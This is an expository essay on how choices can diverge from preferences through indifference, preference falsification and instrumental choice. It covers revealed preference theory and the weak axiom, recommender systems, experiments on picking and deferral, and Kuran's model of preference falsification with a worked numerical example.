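# Three ways choices can diverge from preferences: indifference, preference falsification and instrumental choice

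## What it takes for a choice to reveal a preference

People learn a lot about what others want by watching what they choose. A host who sees a guest take lemon cake over chocolate will probably offer lemon next time. Economists turned this inference into a formal method called revealed preference. Engineers use a version of it when they build recommendation software for video apps, news feeds and online shops.

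The inference from choice to preference can fail even when the chooser knows what she is doing. She may have no preference between the options and just take one. She may choose with an audience in mind, to avoid being linked with a group or a view. Or she may want an option only for what it leads to. Explaining these failures requires a definition of preference that does not already mention choice, and a statement of the assumptions behind the inference.

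### Preference as a comparative evaluation

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, a definition that follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Because it is an evaluation, it concerns what is good or worth doing rather than what is true. It belongs to a particular person, so Ana can prefer tea to coffee without tea being the better drink. It also requires a comparison, whereas a person can like or want something without comparing it to anything else.

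On this understanding, a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, although some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. The difference is clearest when someone has a preference but no choice to make. For example, a person who enters a raffle can prefer winning the car to winning the holiday, even though ticket-holders don't choose which prize they win.

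Logicians write A ≻ B for strict preference, which means that the person ranks A above B. They write A ∼ B for indifference, which means that she ranks the two as equally good. Weak preference, A ≽ B, covers both possibilities: in her eyes A is at least as good as B. Weak preference is enough to recover the other two relations:

- A ≻ B holds when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- A ∼ B holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

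Someone who strictly prefers A to B cannot strictly prefer B to A or be indifferent between them. Most economic models also assume that, for any two options, a person considers one at least as good as the other (A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both). This assumption excludes people with incomplete preferences, who don't rank some pairs of options, even as equals.

### Menus, choice functions and the weak axiom

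A menu is the set of options available when someone makes a choice. A choice function, C, assigns to every menu the options that the person has not ruled out, of which there is always at least one. If a diner would happily order the soup or the salad but never the pâté, then C({soup, salad, pâté}) = {soup, salad}. An observer who sees the diner order the soup cannot tell from that order alone whether the salad was also acceptable.

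The weak axiom of revealed preference links choices from different menus. If a person would take X from some menu that also contains Y, the axiom requires that, on every menu containing both, she takes Y only if she would take X as well. Put loosely, adding or removing other options must not lead her to choose Y over X.

Suppose a visitor can stay at a friend's house for tea (T) or go home (H), and he stays, so C({T, H}) = {T}. On his next visit the friend also offers coffee (K), and he has coffee, so C({T, H, K}) = {K}. These choices satisfy the axiom, and the ranking K ≻ T ≻ H accounts for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that violates it, in which the friend offers tea or cocaine (D) on the second visit and the visitor goes home, so C({T, H, D}) = {H}. He earlier chose tea over going home, but now he goes home even though tea is available, so no single ranking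 of the three options produces both choices. His choices are still reasonable, because he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine that made staying for tea less appealing. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point in 1993 that a menu can carry information about the options on it.

The axiom matters because of a theorem that Schenone (2023) calls a foundational result in economic theory. A person's choices obey the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking would produce them. (A ranking is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.) The theorem guarantees that some ranking fits the choices, but not that the chooser holds it. For example, a man might privately prefer cartoons to documentaries but always put on a documentary when he is with colleagues. If an economist observes him only in their company, his choices obey the axiom, but the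 ranking that fits them is the reverse of his own.

### Samuelson's proposal and the method that grew out of it

The weak axiom began as part of an attempt to do without psychology. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes how the economists of the 1870s explained demand by utility, which they understood as a quantity of felt pleasure. By the 1930s their successors had given up measuring pleasure and kept only consumers' mental rankings of better and worse. Paul Samuelson, in a 1938 article in *Economica*, thought this change did not go far enough. He argued that if introspection cannot tell us how utility behaves, many will doubt that it can tell us how indifference behaves. He complained that even the most modern analysis of his day showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start again from observable choices. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*,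 he also wanted to know whether one can tell from what a consumer buys if a change in prices has left her better off.

A shopper buys three apples and one pear for 7 in a week when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. She could have bought one apple and three pears for 5, so economists count the first basket as revealed preferred to the second. The next week, the prices swap. If she now pays 7 for one apple and three pears, when three apples and one pear would cost 5, she violates the weak axiom.

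*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how others turned this idea into a practical test. In 1950, Houthakker extended it from pairs of choices to chains. If a consumer's choices reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, they must not also reveal a preference for C over A. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that economists could observe a consumer's entire demand, meaning what the consumer would buy at any prices and income. In 1967, Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases instead, and in 1982 Varian provided a fast algorithm for doing so.

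In their account, how much a choice reveals also depends on prices. In the first week, the shopper could have bought the rejected basket and one more apple for the same 7. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must rank the basket she bought strictly above the one she rejected. When the two baskets cost the same, the theory implies only that she finds the chosen one at least as good. There is no such price difference between two free videos of the same length.

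Economists have mostly not followed Samuelson in eliminating mental states, and he may have later changed his own mind about it. They kept his methods, but many, including Demuynck and Hjertstrand, now treat choices as information about the ranking in the consumer's head, which Samuelson wanted choices to replace.

### From a click to a want

Recommender systems apply the same inference on a very large scale. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting the user's behaviour from past behaviour. *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) outlines how the systems on large platforms typically work. A quick, rough filter retrieves a set of candidates. A heavier model then ranks them, usually by a weighted sum of scores that include predictions of how the user will engage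 with each item, survey-based measures of quality and checks against the platform's policies. A last pass reorders the list for secondary aims such as variety. The engagement predictions come from logs of what people saw, clicked and liked, and how long they lingered. Direct questions play a small part. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), recommenders put them mainly to new members, who rate a few items at the start. Designers also tend to evaluate the results by behaviour. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) called this reliance on behaviour the dominant paradigm for building and evaluating recommenders. Ten years later, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) still says that the standard measures treat what users do as the ground truth about their satisfaction.

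Researchers sometimes infer preferences from behaviour explicitly. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) suggests that when a person watches some films on Netflix and not others, this can be interpreted as a preference for the films watched. That inference requires knowing which films the person was shown, since they could not have passed over a film that never appeared on the screen. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) points out that traditional recommendation models ignore which competing items appeared beside the chosen one, and proposes a model that takes them into account. Including the alternatives improves the inference, but does not establish that the choice reflects a preference. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and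 welfare relate.

Consider the simplest possible case. A viewer sees two videos, A and B, and clicks A. An observer concludes that she wants A more. Even if she saw both videos clearly and did what she meant to do, the conclusion follows only with the help of three unstated premises:

1. She ranks one of the videos above the other.
2. Her click expresses her own ranking, and not one that she is showing to an audience.
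3. The ranking concerns the video itself, and not what watching it will lead to.

Indifference makes the claim about ranking false. If the viewer finds the two videos equally good, has to click something, and clicks A, the observer is wrong to conclude that she strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). The observer can still conclude that she finds A at least as good as B (A ≽ B), because she chose A when B was available. If her preference is incomplete, even this weaker conclusion doesn't follow. The formal theory has the same limit. On the simplest method of deriving preferences from choices, one choice of A from a menu containing B establishes A ≽ B. Establishing A ≻ B also requires knowing that she would never choose B from any menu containing A, which a single click can't show.

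Preference falsification occurs when someone conveys a preference that differs from her private one because she feels social pressure. Suppose the viewer is choosing a video in front of friends who despise B and everyone who watches it. She would enjoy B more, but she clicks A, so her click expresses her friends' ranking rather than her own. An observer who infers that she prefers A gets her ranking of the two videos themselves backwards, whereas with indifference he would only overstate it.

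An observer can also get the order backwards when the viewer chooses in private, if she makes an instrumental choice, that is, picks an option only for what she expects it to bring about. Video A is a dull lecture, video B is a comedy, and she has a test on the lecture tomorrow. She clicks A because she wants to pass. She isn't hiding her preferences, but her click reflects a preference for passing over failing, not for the lecture over the comedy. Philosophers have long noticed that preferences over goods are ambiguous in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose preference between a load of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter.

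It would be wrong to conclude that the clicks in front of the friends and before the test reveal nothing. Each video comes in a package with its consequences. Write a for everything else that follows from clicking A, and b for everything else that follows from clicking B: the friends' approval or contempt, the mark in the test. What the click supports is

(A with a) ≽ (B with b),

and this may well be true, even strictly true. The viewer may sincerely prefer an evening of A among friendly company to an evening of B among hostile company. What does not follow is that she would still favour A if the consequences were the same either way, and this is what people ordinarily mean when they say that she likes the video more. Where a and b really are the same, or where she does not care about the difference, the inference to the videos themselves is sound again, in its weak form.

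For some purposes, it is enough to know that someone prefers an option together with its consequences. An engineer who only needs to predict a viewer's next click can ignore the fact that she watches lectures to prepare for tests, as long as she has another test next week. His predictions will fail when the tests end, and he will be wrong if he treats the lectures she has watched as a guide to what she would enjoy on a free evening.

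### Mistakes, lack of options and temptation

Critics of revealed preference more often focus on inadequate information, limited options and weak self-control. Lazar and colleagues, for example, contrast the preferences that behaviour reveals with considered preferences, the choices people would make without these problems. Solving them would not rule out indifference, preference falsification or instrumental choice. A viewer could still click at random between two videos she likes equally, put on a film for the benefit of her guests, or sit through a lecture because of a test.

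Someone who makes a mistake has a false belief about what she is choosing. For example, she might click a picture of a concert and get an advertisement. She wanted the concert, for herself and for its own sake, and was wrong only about which video contained it.

A lack of good options does not stop a choice from revealing how someone ranks the ones available. If a viewer finds only two dull videos and picks the less dull one, her choice shows that she prefers it to the other, but not that she likes it or would choose it if better videos were available.

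Temptation comes closest to the cases above, because a tempted person also acts against a ranking she holds. But she may be alone, and she may want nothing beyond the video itself. Her impulse conflicts with her own longer-term view, so privacy would not remove the conflict. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the situation to a bowl of potato chips at a party, which a guest empties almost without noticing while hoping the host will take it away.

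Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two "minds" who moves through a stream of posts or videos. After each item, with probability p, an impulsive system 1 carries her straight on to the next. Otherwise, a far-sighted system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability 1 − q that system 2 has had enough and will get nothing more out of the session. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Without system 1, longer sessions would mean happier users, and a platform could safely use time spent as a measure of what people want. With system 1, a user who has had enough stays for p/(1 − p) further items on average. If p is 0.9, that makes nine items she would rather have skipped, and the platform logs each of them as engagement. Even a platform that wants only to please her will keep showing her such items if it trusts those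 logs.

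## Indifference: choosing when neither option is preferred

A shopper who wants a tin of tomato soup may face a shelf of forty identical tins. She has no reason to prefer one to another, but she takes one. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. In their terms, a person chooses when her preferences between the options determine what she takes, and picks when she is indifferent between them but takes one because she would rather have one than none.

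Picking is common even though few things on sale are exact duplicates. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew explains that people also pick when they don't care about the differences they know of, or when they don't know what the differences are. A shopper may not care that two brands of salt come in different boxes, or may not know about differences between two hotels that would matter to her. Sunstein adds in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people often pick online, and even in the voting booth.

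People cannot use reasons to decide which tin to take, so they decide some other way. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes picking from randomizing, deferring and judging. A coin toss is a natural way to randomize. *Why Be Random?* describes a Bayesian view on which a person may rationally leave a decision to a coin only if the options look equally attractive to her. But tossing a coin still involves some picking, because someone has to decide that heads means the left-hand tin, and she has no more reason for that than for the reverse.

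A shopper can also adopt a policy of always taking the left-hand tin. According to Pettigrew, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser argued in a footnote that such policies refute the theory of revealed preference. The shopper's choices obey the weak axiom and fit a ranking with the left-hand tin on top, but she adopted the policy because she was indifferent. The footnote's conclusion is slightly too strong, because such policies refute only the inference from choice to strict preference.

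Some economists deny that anyone can choose without a preference. Murray Rothbard, quoted in *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference*, held that a person who is really indifferent between two alternatives "cannot and will not choose between them", so no action ever demonstrates indifference. The shopper prefers soup to no soup, which explains why she bought a tin. Rothbard's view implies that she also preferred the tin she took to the one next to it. The only evidence for this second preference is that she took the tin, and if that is enough, "preferring" just means "taking". If a preference is instead a comparative evaluation, a habit or the position of her hand can explain why she took this tin, and she need not rank it above the others.

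### Buridan's ass

In a story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, doubts that indifference explains the ass's behaviour. An indifferent ass would lose nothing by eating from either pile, so it would have no reason to hesitate. The story makes more sense if the ass could not rank the piles at all.

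Sen then uses the story to criticize revealed preference. If the ass had eaten from the left-hand pile (L), an observer would have presumed that it found that pile at least as good as the right-hand one (R). This would have been wrong, because in Sen's version the ass had no ranking of the two piles, though it presumably preferred either to starving.

So a single observation, that the animal ate from L when R was available, fits three different states:

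- L ≻ R, if the ass prefers the left-hand pile.
- L ∼ R, if it finds them equally good.
- Neither L ≽ R nor R ≽ L, if it has no ranking of them.

Watching the ass for longer may not show whether it is indifferent. If it goes left every day, it may prefer L or it may have a habit. If it sometimes goes left and sometimes right, it probably doesn't have a strict and stable preference, but either indifference or an incomplete preference would explain the variation.

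### Equal value, no ranking and differences too small to notice

A person who finds two options equal in value has reached that judgement by comparing them. Most people value two £10 notes equally. Someone who does ranks anything she prefers to one note above the other note too, and she would swap one for the other in return for any gain, however small.

A person with an incomplete preference neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three such cases. Sometimes she could discover her ranking with more information or thought. Sometimes she could settle on any of several rankings, and nothing yet determines which. In other cases she may never be able to settle the matter. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction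 of the giant panda. It would be odd to say she finds the two equally bad, because an offer to spare one block of stone from the pyramids would bring her no closer to an answer.

Gaps in a person's preference ranking are often harmless. Someone who must take one of five objects and knows she likes A best doesn't need to rank the other four.

People also say they have no preference when the options differ by too little to notice. The standard example uses 1,000 cups of coffee, numbered C₀ to C₉₉₉, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference between C₀ and C₁, so she is indifferent between them. The same goes for C₁ and C₂, and so on up to C₉₉₈ and C₉₉₉. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between C₀ and C₉₉₉, but she prefers C₀ because C₉₉₉ tastes sweet.

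A more specific version shows where the trouble lies. Suppose she notices differences of 100 grains or more, and no smaller ones. Then

C₀ ∼ C₅₀, C₅₀ ∼ C₁₀₀, but C₀ ≻ C₁₀₀.

No complete and transitive ranking fits these three judgements. One response is to accept that real people's indifference is not transitive. Another is to say that the drinker does not really find neighbouring cups equally good, but fails to detect which is better. One reason to favour the second response is that she can discover a difference between two cups that taste the same side by side by comparing each with a third. C₉₉ and C₁₀₀ taste the same to her, but she can tell C₁₀₀ from C₀ and cannot tell C₉₉ from C₀. An observer who saw only her choice between C₉₉ and C₁₀₀ could not distinguish it from a choice between two identical cups.

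### The small-improvement test

Equal value and the lack of a ranking respond differently to a small bonus. Suppose that a person has no preference between A and B, and someone adds one cent to B. Write B⁺ for B with the cent. If she found A and B equally good, and likes having a cent more than not having it, then she should now prefer B⁺ to A:

B⁺ ≻ B and B ∼ A, therefore B⁺ ≻ A.

If someone has no ranking of A and B, adding a cent to one option need not give her one. For example, a student who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music will probably still be unable to rank them after the law firm raises its offer by a cent.

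The test should run in both directions, because a person who takes B⁺ may already have preferred B. The table shows the expected choices of someone who notices the cent and wants it.

| Her ranking of A and B | Offered A or B⁺ | Offered A⁺ or B |
|---|---|---|
| A above B, by more than a cent | takes A | takes A⁺ |
| Equal in value | takes B⁺ | takes A⁺ |
| B above A, by more than a cent | takes B⁺ | takes B |
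| No ranking | may take either | may take either |

If she takes A over B⁺ and B over A⁺, no complete and transitive ranking can account for her choices, since it would have to satisfy A ≽ B⁺ ≻ B ≽ A⁺ ≻ A and so place A above itself. The other patterns are weaker evidence. A person with no ranking may take the option with the extra cent both times because she needs a tiebreaker, and she then looks indifferent. If she happens to take A both times, she looks as if she prefers it. A person who prefers A to B by less than a cent's worth will also take the option with the extra cent both times.

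The test also assumes that the bonus makes an option slightly more attractive and changes nothing else about the choice. Many people would ignore a single cent, and an indifferent person who does so will keep picking as before. A larger sum gets her attention but can outweigh a real preference. An offer of money to take B may also make her wonder what is wrong with B, just as the visitor learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

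The test also goes wrong when people cannot detect small differences. The coffee drinker finds C₅₀ and C₁₀₀ equally good. Removing all the sugar from C₁₀₀ turns it into C₀, and she can taste the improvement (C₀ ≻ C₁₀₀). But she cannot taste any difference between C₀ and C₅₀, so she does not prefer C₀ to C₅₀. The test therefore implies that she has no ranking of C₅₀ and C₁₀₀, when in fact she consistently dislikes sugar but cannot taste small differences in it.

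### Indifference and indecision in choice theory

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok gave the distinction a general form in a 2006 paper, *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* The standard theory assumes that a person finds acceptable whatever is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Someone with an incomplete preference may have no such option. Eliaz and Ok assume instead that she finds an option acceptable if she ranks nothing else on the menu above it:

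C(M) = {x in M : there is no y in M with y ≻ x}.

The two rules give the same result when her preferences are complete, but can give different results when they are not. Suppose she would accept either A or B when these are the only options, and B⁺, which she prefers to B, is then added. If she was indifferent between A and B, she also prefers B⁺ to A, so she now accepts only B⁺. If she had no ranking of A and B, she prefers B⁺ to B but not to A, so she still accepts A but no longer accepts B, and C({A, B, B⁺}) = {A, B⁺}.

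This violates the weak axiom, so Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom of "revealed non-inferiority". Under their axiom, a person must accept option X from a menu if, for each option Y she accepts there, she would take X from some menu that contains Y. B fails this condition because she never takes it when B⁺ is available. Their axiom therefore permits the undecided person's pattern of choices and allows it to be read as evidence about her preferences, whereas the weak axiom would count it as a mistake.

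The approach requires an observer to know every option that the person would have accepted from each menu. A shop or a website normally lacks this data, because she usually takes only one option. Here too, the coffee drinker would behave like the undecided person, because adding C₀ to a menu of C₅₀ and C₁₀₀ rules out C₁₀₀ and leaves C₅₀.

Eric Danan's 2008 paper *Revealed Preference and Indifferent Selection* considers the case where the observer sees only what a person takes. It develops a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage about small sums of money. Suppose she takes A when offered A or B. If she is indifferent, she will switch to B when any bonus is added to it. If she strictly prefers A, she will still take A when the bonus on B is small enough, provided her preferences are continuous, meaning that very small changes to an option do not reverse a strict preference. Switching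 for any bonus, however small, is therefore the sign of indifference. In theory, this removes the worry about preferences worth less than a cent, because the observer can keep lowering the bonus, but in practice he will soon reach sums that nobody cares about. He can also still mistake a person with no ranking for one who prefers A, since both may turn down a small bonus on B.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer looked for indecision by letting people wait, in an experiment described in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022). Subjects could commit to a lottery or to a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or keep both options open for a week without a bonus. Someone who prefers the lottery should commit to it and take the bonus, and someone who finds the two equally good should commit to either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted a subject who gave up the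 bonus to wait as having no ranking yet. She might instead have had a ranking that she expected to change during the week.

### Letting people select more than one option

Most experiments require subjects to choose exactly one option from each menu, so subjects who are indifferent can't show it. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let subjects choose one or more. He used six bundles, each consisting of two £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants in St Andrews. Subjects chose from 50 menus of two, three or four bundles. He excluded three of the 141 participants, who had chosen every bundle on every menu, leaving a sample of 138.

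The payments were meant to give subjects a reason to tick honestly. Every subject started with £2.40. At the end, one of the 50 menus was drawn at random, and she received a bundle from it. If she had ticked only some of the bundles on that menu, she picked one bundle from the menu to take home, keeping the £2.40 if she had ticked it and only £1.20 if she had not. If she had ticked them all, she kept the £2.40 and a random number decided which bundle she received. Ticking everything was therefore safe for an indifferent person, but someone with a favourite could end up with a bundle she liked less.

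On menus of two bundles, subjects ticked both 16% of the time. On menus of three, they ticked two bundles 47% of the time and all three 7% of the time. Overall, 71% of subjects ticked every bundle on at least one menu.

Few people make 50 decisions without contradicting themselves, so for each subject Gerasimou calculated the smallest number of decisions he would have to discard for a single complete and transitive ranking, with or without ties, to explain the rest. This score averaged about 11, while simulated subjects who ticked at random never scored below 25. Gerasimou concentrated on the 100 human subjects who scored 15 or less, whom he regarded as approximately rational. For 83 of them, the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie between different bundles. His figure of 83% therefore describes the more consistent subjects, and those 83 people are about 60% of the whole sample.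 The 100 subjects averaged 3.3 ties out of 15 possible comparisons between two bundles.

These ties may not all be cases of indifference. A subject lost nothing by ticking a second-best bundle as long as she left at least one other bundle unticked, because she could still take her favourite at the end. Someone who could not rank two of the bundles could also tick both and put off the decision. The results give some reason to think that this happened. Subjects ticked exactly two bundles on 47% of menus of three, but two bundles could have tied for first place, with the third behind, on at most 29%. If 16% of pairs were ties, a menu of three, which contains three pairs, would contain 0.49 ties on average, and the menus on which all three bundles tied account for about 0.20 of that.

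The discrepancy could also mean that the menus of two understate indifference. An indifferent subject gained nothing by ticking both bundles, and might have ticked one out of habit or to avoid the random draw. Other people enjoy random draws, and might tick everything without finding the bundles equal. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva that Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention, subjects were often willing to pay a small amount to have their choice made at random. Gerasimou's results are good evidence that ties are common when people choose between similar gift cards, but the exact figure depends on how subjects used the extra ticks.

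### Letting people put off the choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues investigated incomplete preferences by comparing people who had to choose with people who could pay to wait. The options were five similarly priced headsets with different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but from a lesser-known brand. All subjects saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. The forced-choice group had to take a headset every time, while the other group could also select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one menu drawn at random, and one subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 of their £7 endowment in the first experiment and 50p of £8 in the second. Switching from one headset to another cost much more, at £4 and £6 respectively.

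Paying to defer a choice makes sense for someone who has not ranked the headsets and hopes to do so, but not for someone who is indifferent, since she could pick either one and keep her money. About a third of the subjects who were allowed to defer did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half of their menus.

When people had to choose, 57% satisfied the weak axiom on every menu, compared with 71% who satisfied it in the choices they did make when they could defer. This difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018). Part of it arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After correcting for how often random choices would pass the same test, Costa-Gomes and colleagues report scores of 0.57 and 0.61, a much smaller gap. They found no significant overall difference in consistency in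 a further experiment that used lotteries instead of headsets.

The difference between forced and deferrable choices was larger for subjects who reported, in a questionnaire, that they find it hard to make up their minds. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. We would expect this if some of the people forced to choose had no ranking to report.

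Costa-Gomes and colleagues also compared two explanations of the deferrals. In the first, subjects have a complete ranking and any deferral is an error. In the second, their ranking has gaps, and they choose only when they rank one headset above all the others on the menu. The second explanation fitted better for 81% of the subjects who deferred, though it fitted perfectly for only 30% of them. One subject chose each of two headsets when the alternatives were clearly worse, but deferred when the menu contained both, with or without the worse ones.

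Deferring does not prove that a preference is incomplete, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, subjects knew that they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so some may have been paying for information. Fifty-eight subjects also deferred on menus with a single headset, which neither incomplete preferences nor wanting information would explain. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis and report that including them strengthens the result. In the second experiment, subjects could not try the headsets, and they deferred about as often.

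### Whether the mistake does any harm

When one person makes a single decision between two options that really are equal to her, it does not matter if an observer mistakes her indifference for a preference. For example, if a shopper finds two tins of soup equally good, and her friend concludes that she prefers the left-hand one and buys it for her, she is as well off as she would have been with the other.

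Making indifferent people choose a single option can lead to a worse outcome when others have a stake in the decision. Gerasimou gives the example of a community that must decide between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora find the two plans equally good. If each person must name one plan, and Basel and Cora choose at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both name the playground. It then wins by two votes to one, although planting trees would have been better for Anna and no worse for anyone else. If Basel and Cora can each name both plans, the trees win by three votes to two.

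Mistaking indifference for preference can also hurt the observer. A shopkeeper who raises the price of the left-hand tins by 10p because they sell faster will find that his customers buy the right-hand ones instead. A video site makes the same mistake when it treats a click on the first item in a list, or a video that autoplay started, as evidence of the viewer's taste. An indifferent viewer loses nothing at first, but she may lose something later if the site keeps using that click to decide what not to show her.

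Differences too small to notice can add up. In an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man wears a pain-inducing device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. No single step increases the pain by an amount he would care about, but eventually he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. An observer could correctly infer from each step that the man did not mind a little more pain, but would be badly wrong to infer that he wanted to end up where those steps led.

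The argument that no harm is done also assumes that the chooser values the options equally, so it does not cover people with incomplete preferences. A patient who cannot rank two treatments may name one because the doctor is waiting for an answer. She may want more time or advice, but a doctor who takes her answer as a preference will not offer them.

### Whether picking creates a preference

Someone who picks without a preference may acquire one by picking. Psychologists have studied this possibility since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate several household products and let each of them take home one of two she had rated. When the women rated the products again, they tended to rate the one they had taken higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. Psychologists call this design the free-choice paradigm. The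 usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good and reduce the discomfort by revising their opinion of it.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen challenged this evidence in 2010, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may not find two products equally attractive even if she gives them the same rating. Suppose a woman's true opinion of a toaster is 7 out of 10 and of a lamp 5, but on the day she gives both a 6. If she can have one, she will probably take the toaster. When she rates them again, her scores will on average be closer to 7 and 5, so the toaster's rating will tend to rise and the lamp's to fall even though her opinion of them hasn't changed. Her choice reflected a preference she already had, which her first ratings didn't show.

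Chen and Risen checked this by having some of their subjects rank the items twice before making their choice. The items these subjects later chose still tended to rise between the two rankings relative to those they rejected, and the choice could not have caused this because it came afterwards.

This criticism undermines the evidence from the early experiments, but the effect could still exist. In a 2010 study of holiday destinations, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem by making sure that subjects' choices could not reveal their existing preferences. They told subjects that two destinations would appear too briefly to read, and asked them to select one. Only meaningless symbols appeared, and the researchers then told subjects which destination they had "chosen". Subjects rated that destination more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the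 selection. Hilla Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman's 2021 meta-analysis of studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem also found that choosing changes preferences to some extent.

A shopper who picked one of two equally good brands of soup may come to like that brand a little more because she picked it. An observer who inferred a preference from her first purchase would have been wrong at the time, but could be right a month later. He couldn't confirm the preference from her later purchases, since she would also keep buying the same brand if she had only formed a habit. He would learn more by offering her a few pence off the other brand.

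## Preference falsification: choosing so as not to be associated with a group or a view

A person falsifies a preference when she chooses something she likes less because of what other people might think of her. This differs from indifference, where a shopper taking one of two identical tins has no preference to act against. Suppose a student likes a pop singer whom her friends consider childish. She plays the singer's songs at home, but at parties she puts on a rock band that she likes less.

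The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed a wider theory of it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A passage quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* defines a person's private preference as what he "would express in the absence of social pressures" and his public preference as the one he conveys to others. The two differ when he gives in to what Kuran calls "perceived social pressures" (quoted in The Hindu). Because the pressure only has to be perceived, the student still falsifies her preference when she puts on the rock band, even if her friends secretly love the singer too.

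### Where Kuran draws the boundaries

Kuran does not count it as preference falsification when a relative misleads a dying man out of kindness by keeping bad medical news from him, because she is hiding a fact and not a wish of her own. He also distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, in which a person only withholds something. The student censors herself if she never mentions the singer, but she falsifies her preference if she puts on the rock band so that her friends will think she likes it. A voter who backs her second choice because her favourite cannot win isn't falsifying her preference either, as long as she votes in a private booth, where nobody can reward or punish her for her vote.

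Other cases are less clear. A waiter's uniform conveys nothing about his taste in shirts, because everyone knows he has to wear it. A tourist who picks the fuller of two restaurants may take the crowd as a sign of good food, in which case other people have changed what she privately wants. An employee who dislikes a plan but keeps quiet when her manager asks for objections lets everyone count her as a supporter. Kuran treats self-censorship as passive and falsification as a performance, but her silence seems to meet his definition of falsification.

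### Outcome, reputation and integrity

In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) models a community that votes publicly while pressure groups compete for its support. Each person cares about which policy the community adopts. She also cares about her reputation, because each camp rewards its friends and punishes its opponents, and about her integrity, because pretending is unpleasant. She falsifies her preference when she gains more than she loses by doing so.

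In a passage that *Quick Take* reproduces, Kuran observes that people sometimes oppose a popular policy even though they know that they are powerless and that their opposition will damage their reputation. They do it out of integrity, because they get some satisfaction from saying what they think. People who hide their views give up that satisfaction.

We should expect people to falsify their preferences more readily in meetings and surveys than in their own purchases, if the social pressure is equally strong, because their answers have less effect on what they get. In a show of hands among thousands of people, one hand almost never changes the result. A voter who raises hers for the side she opposes therefore gives up almost nothing in policy, and she mainly weighs her reputation against her integrity. A diner or a film viewer gets whatever she picks, so if she falsifies her preference,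 she ends up with a dish or a film she likes less.

In Kuran's model, a policy with few private supporters can win strong public support. A secret ballot removes this possibility, but even a secret vote can be hard to interpret, because the candidates may all have taken the same position to avoid being shamed, and a voter who supports a party may dislike half of its programme.

### An example with numbers

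Suppose a person values option A at 10 and option B at 6, and that being seen with A would cost her 8. If q is the probability that someone sees her, A is worth 10 − 8q to her on average, while B is worth 6 whether anyone sees her or not. She picks B when

10 − 8q < 6, which means 8q > 4, or q > 0.5.

If the chance that someone will see her is q = 0.25, A is worth 8 and she picks it. At q = 0.75, A is worth only 4 and she picks B. At q = 0.5 she has no reason to favour either. She ranks A above B in all three cases, and her choice varies only because the chance of being seen does.

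Integrity raises the audience risk she will accept before she pretends to prefer B. If the discomfort of acting against her own taste lowers B's value to her by 1, to 5, she switches at q = 0.625.

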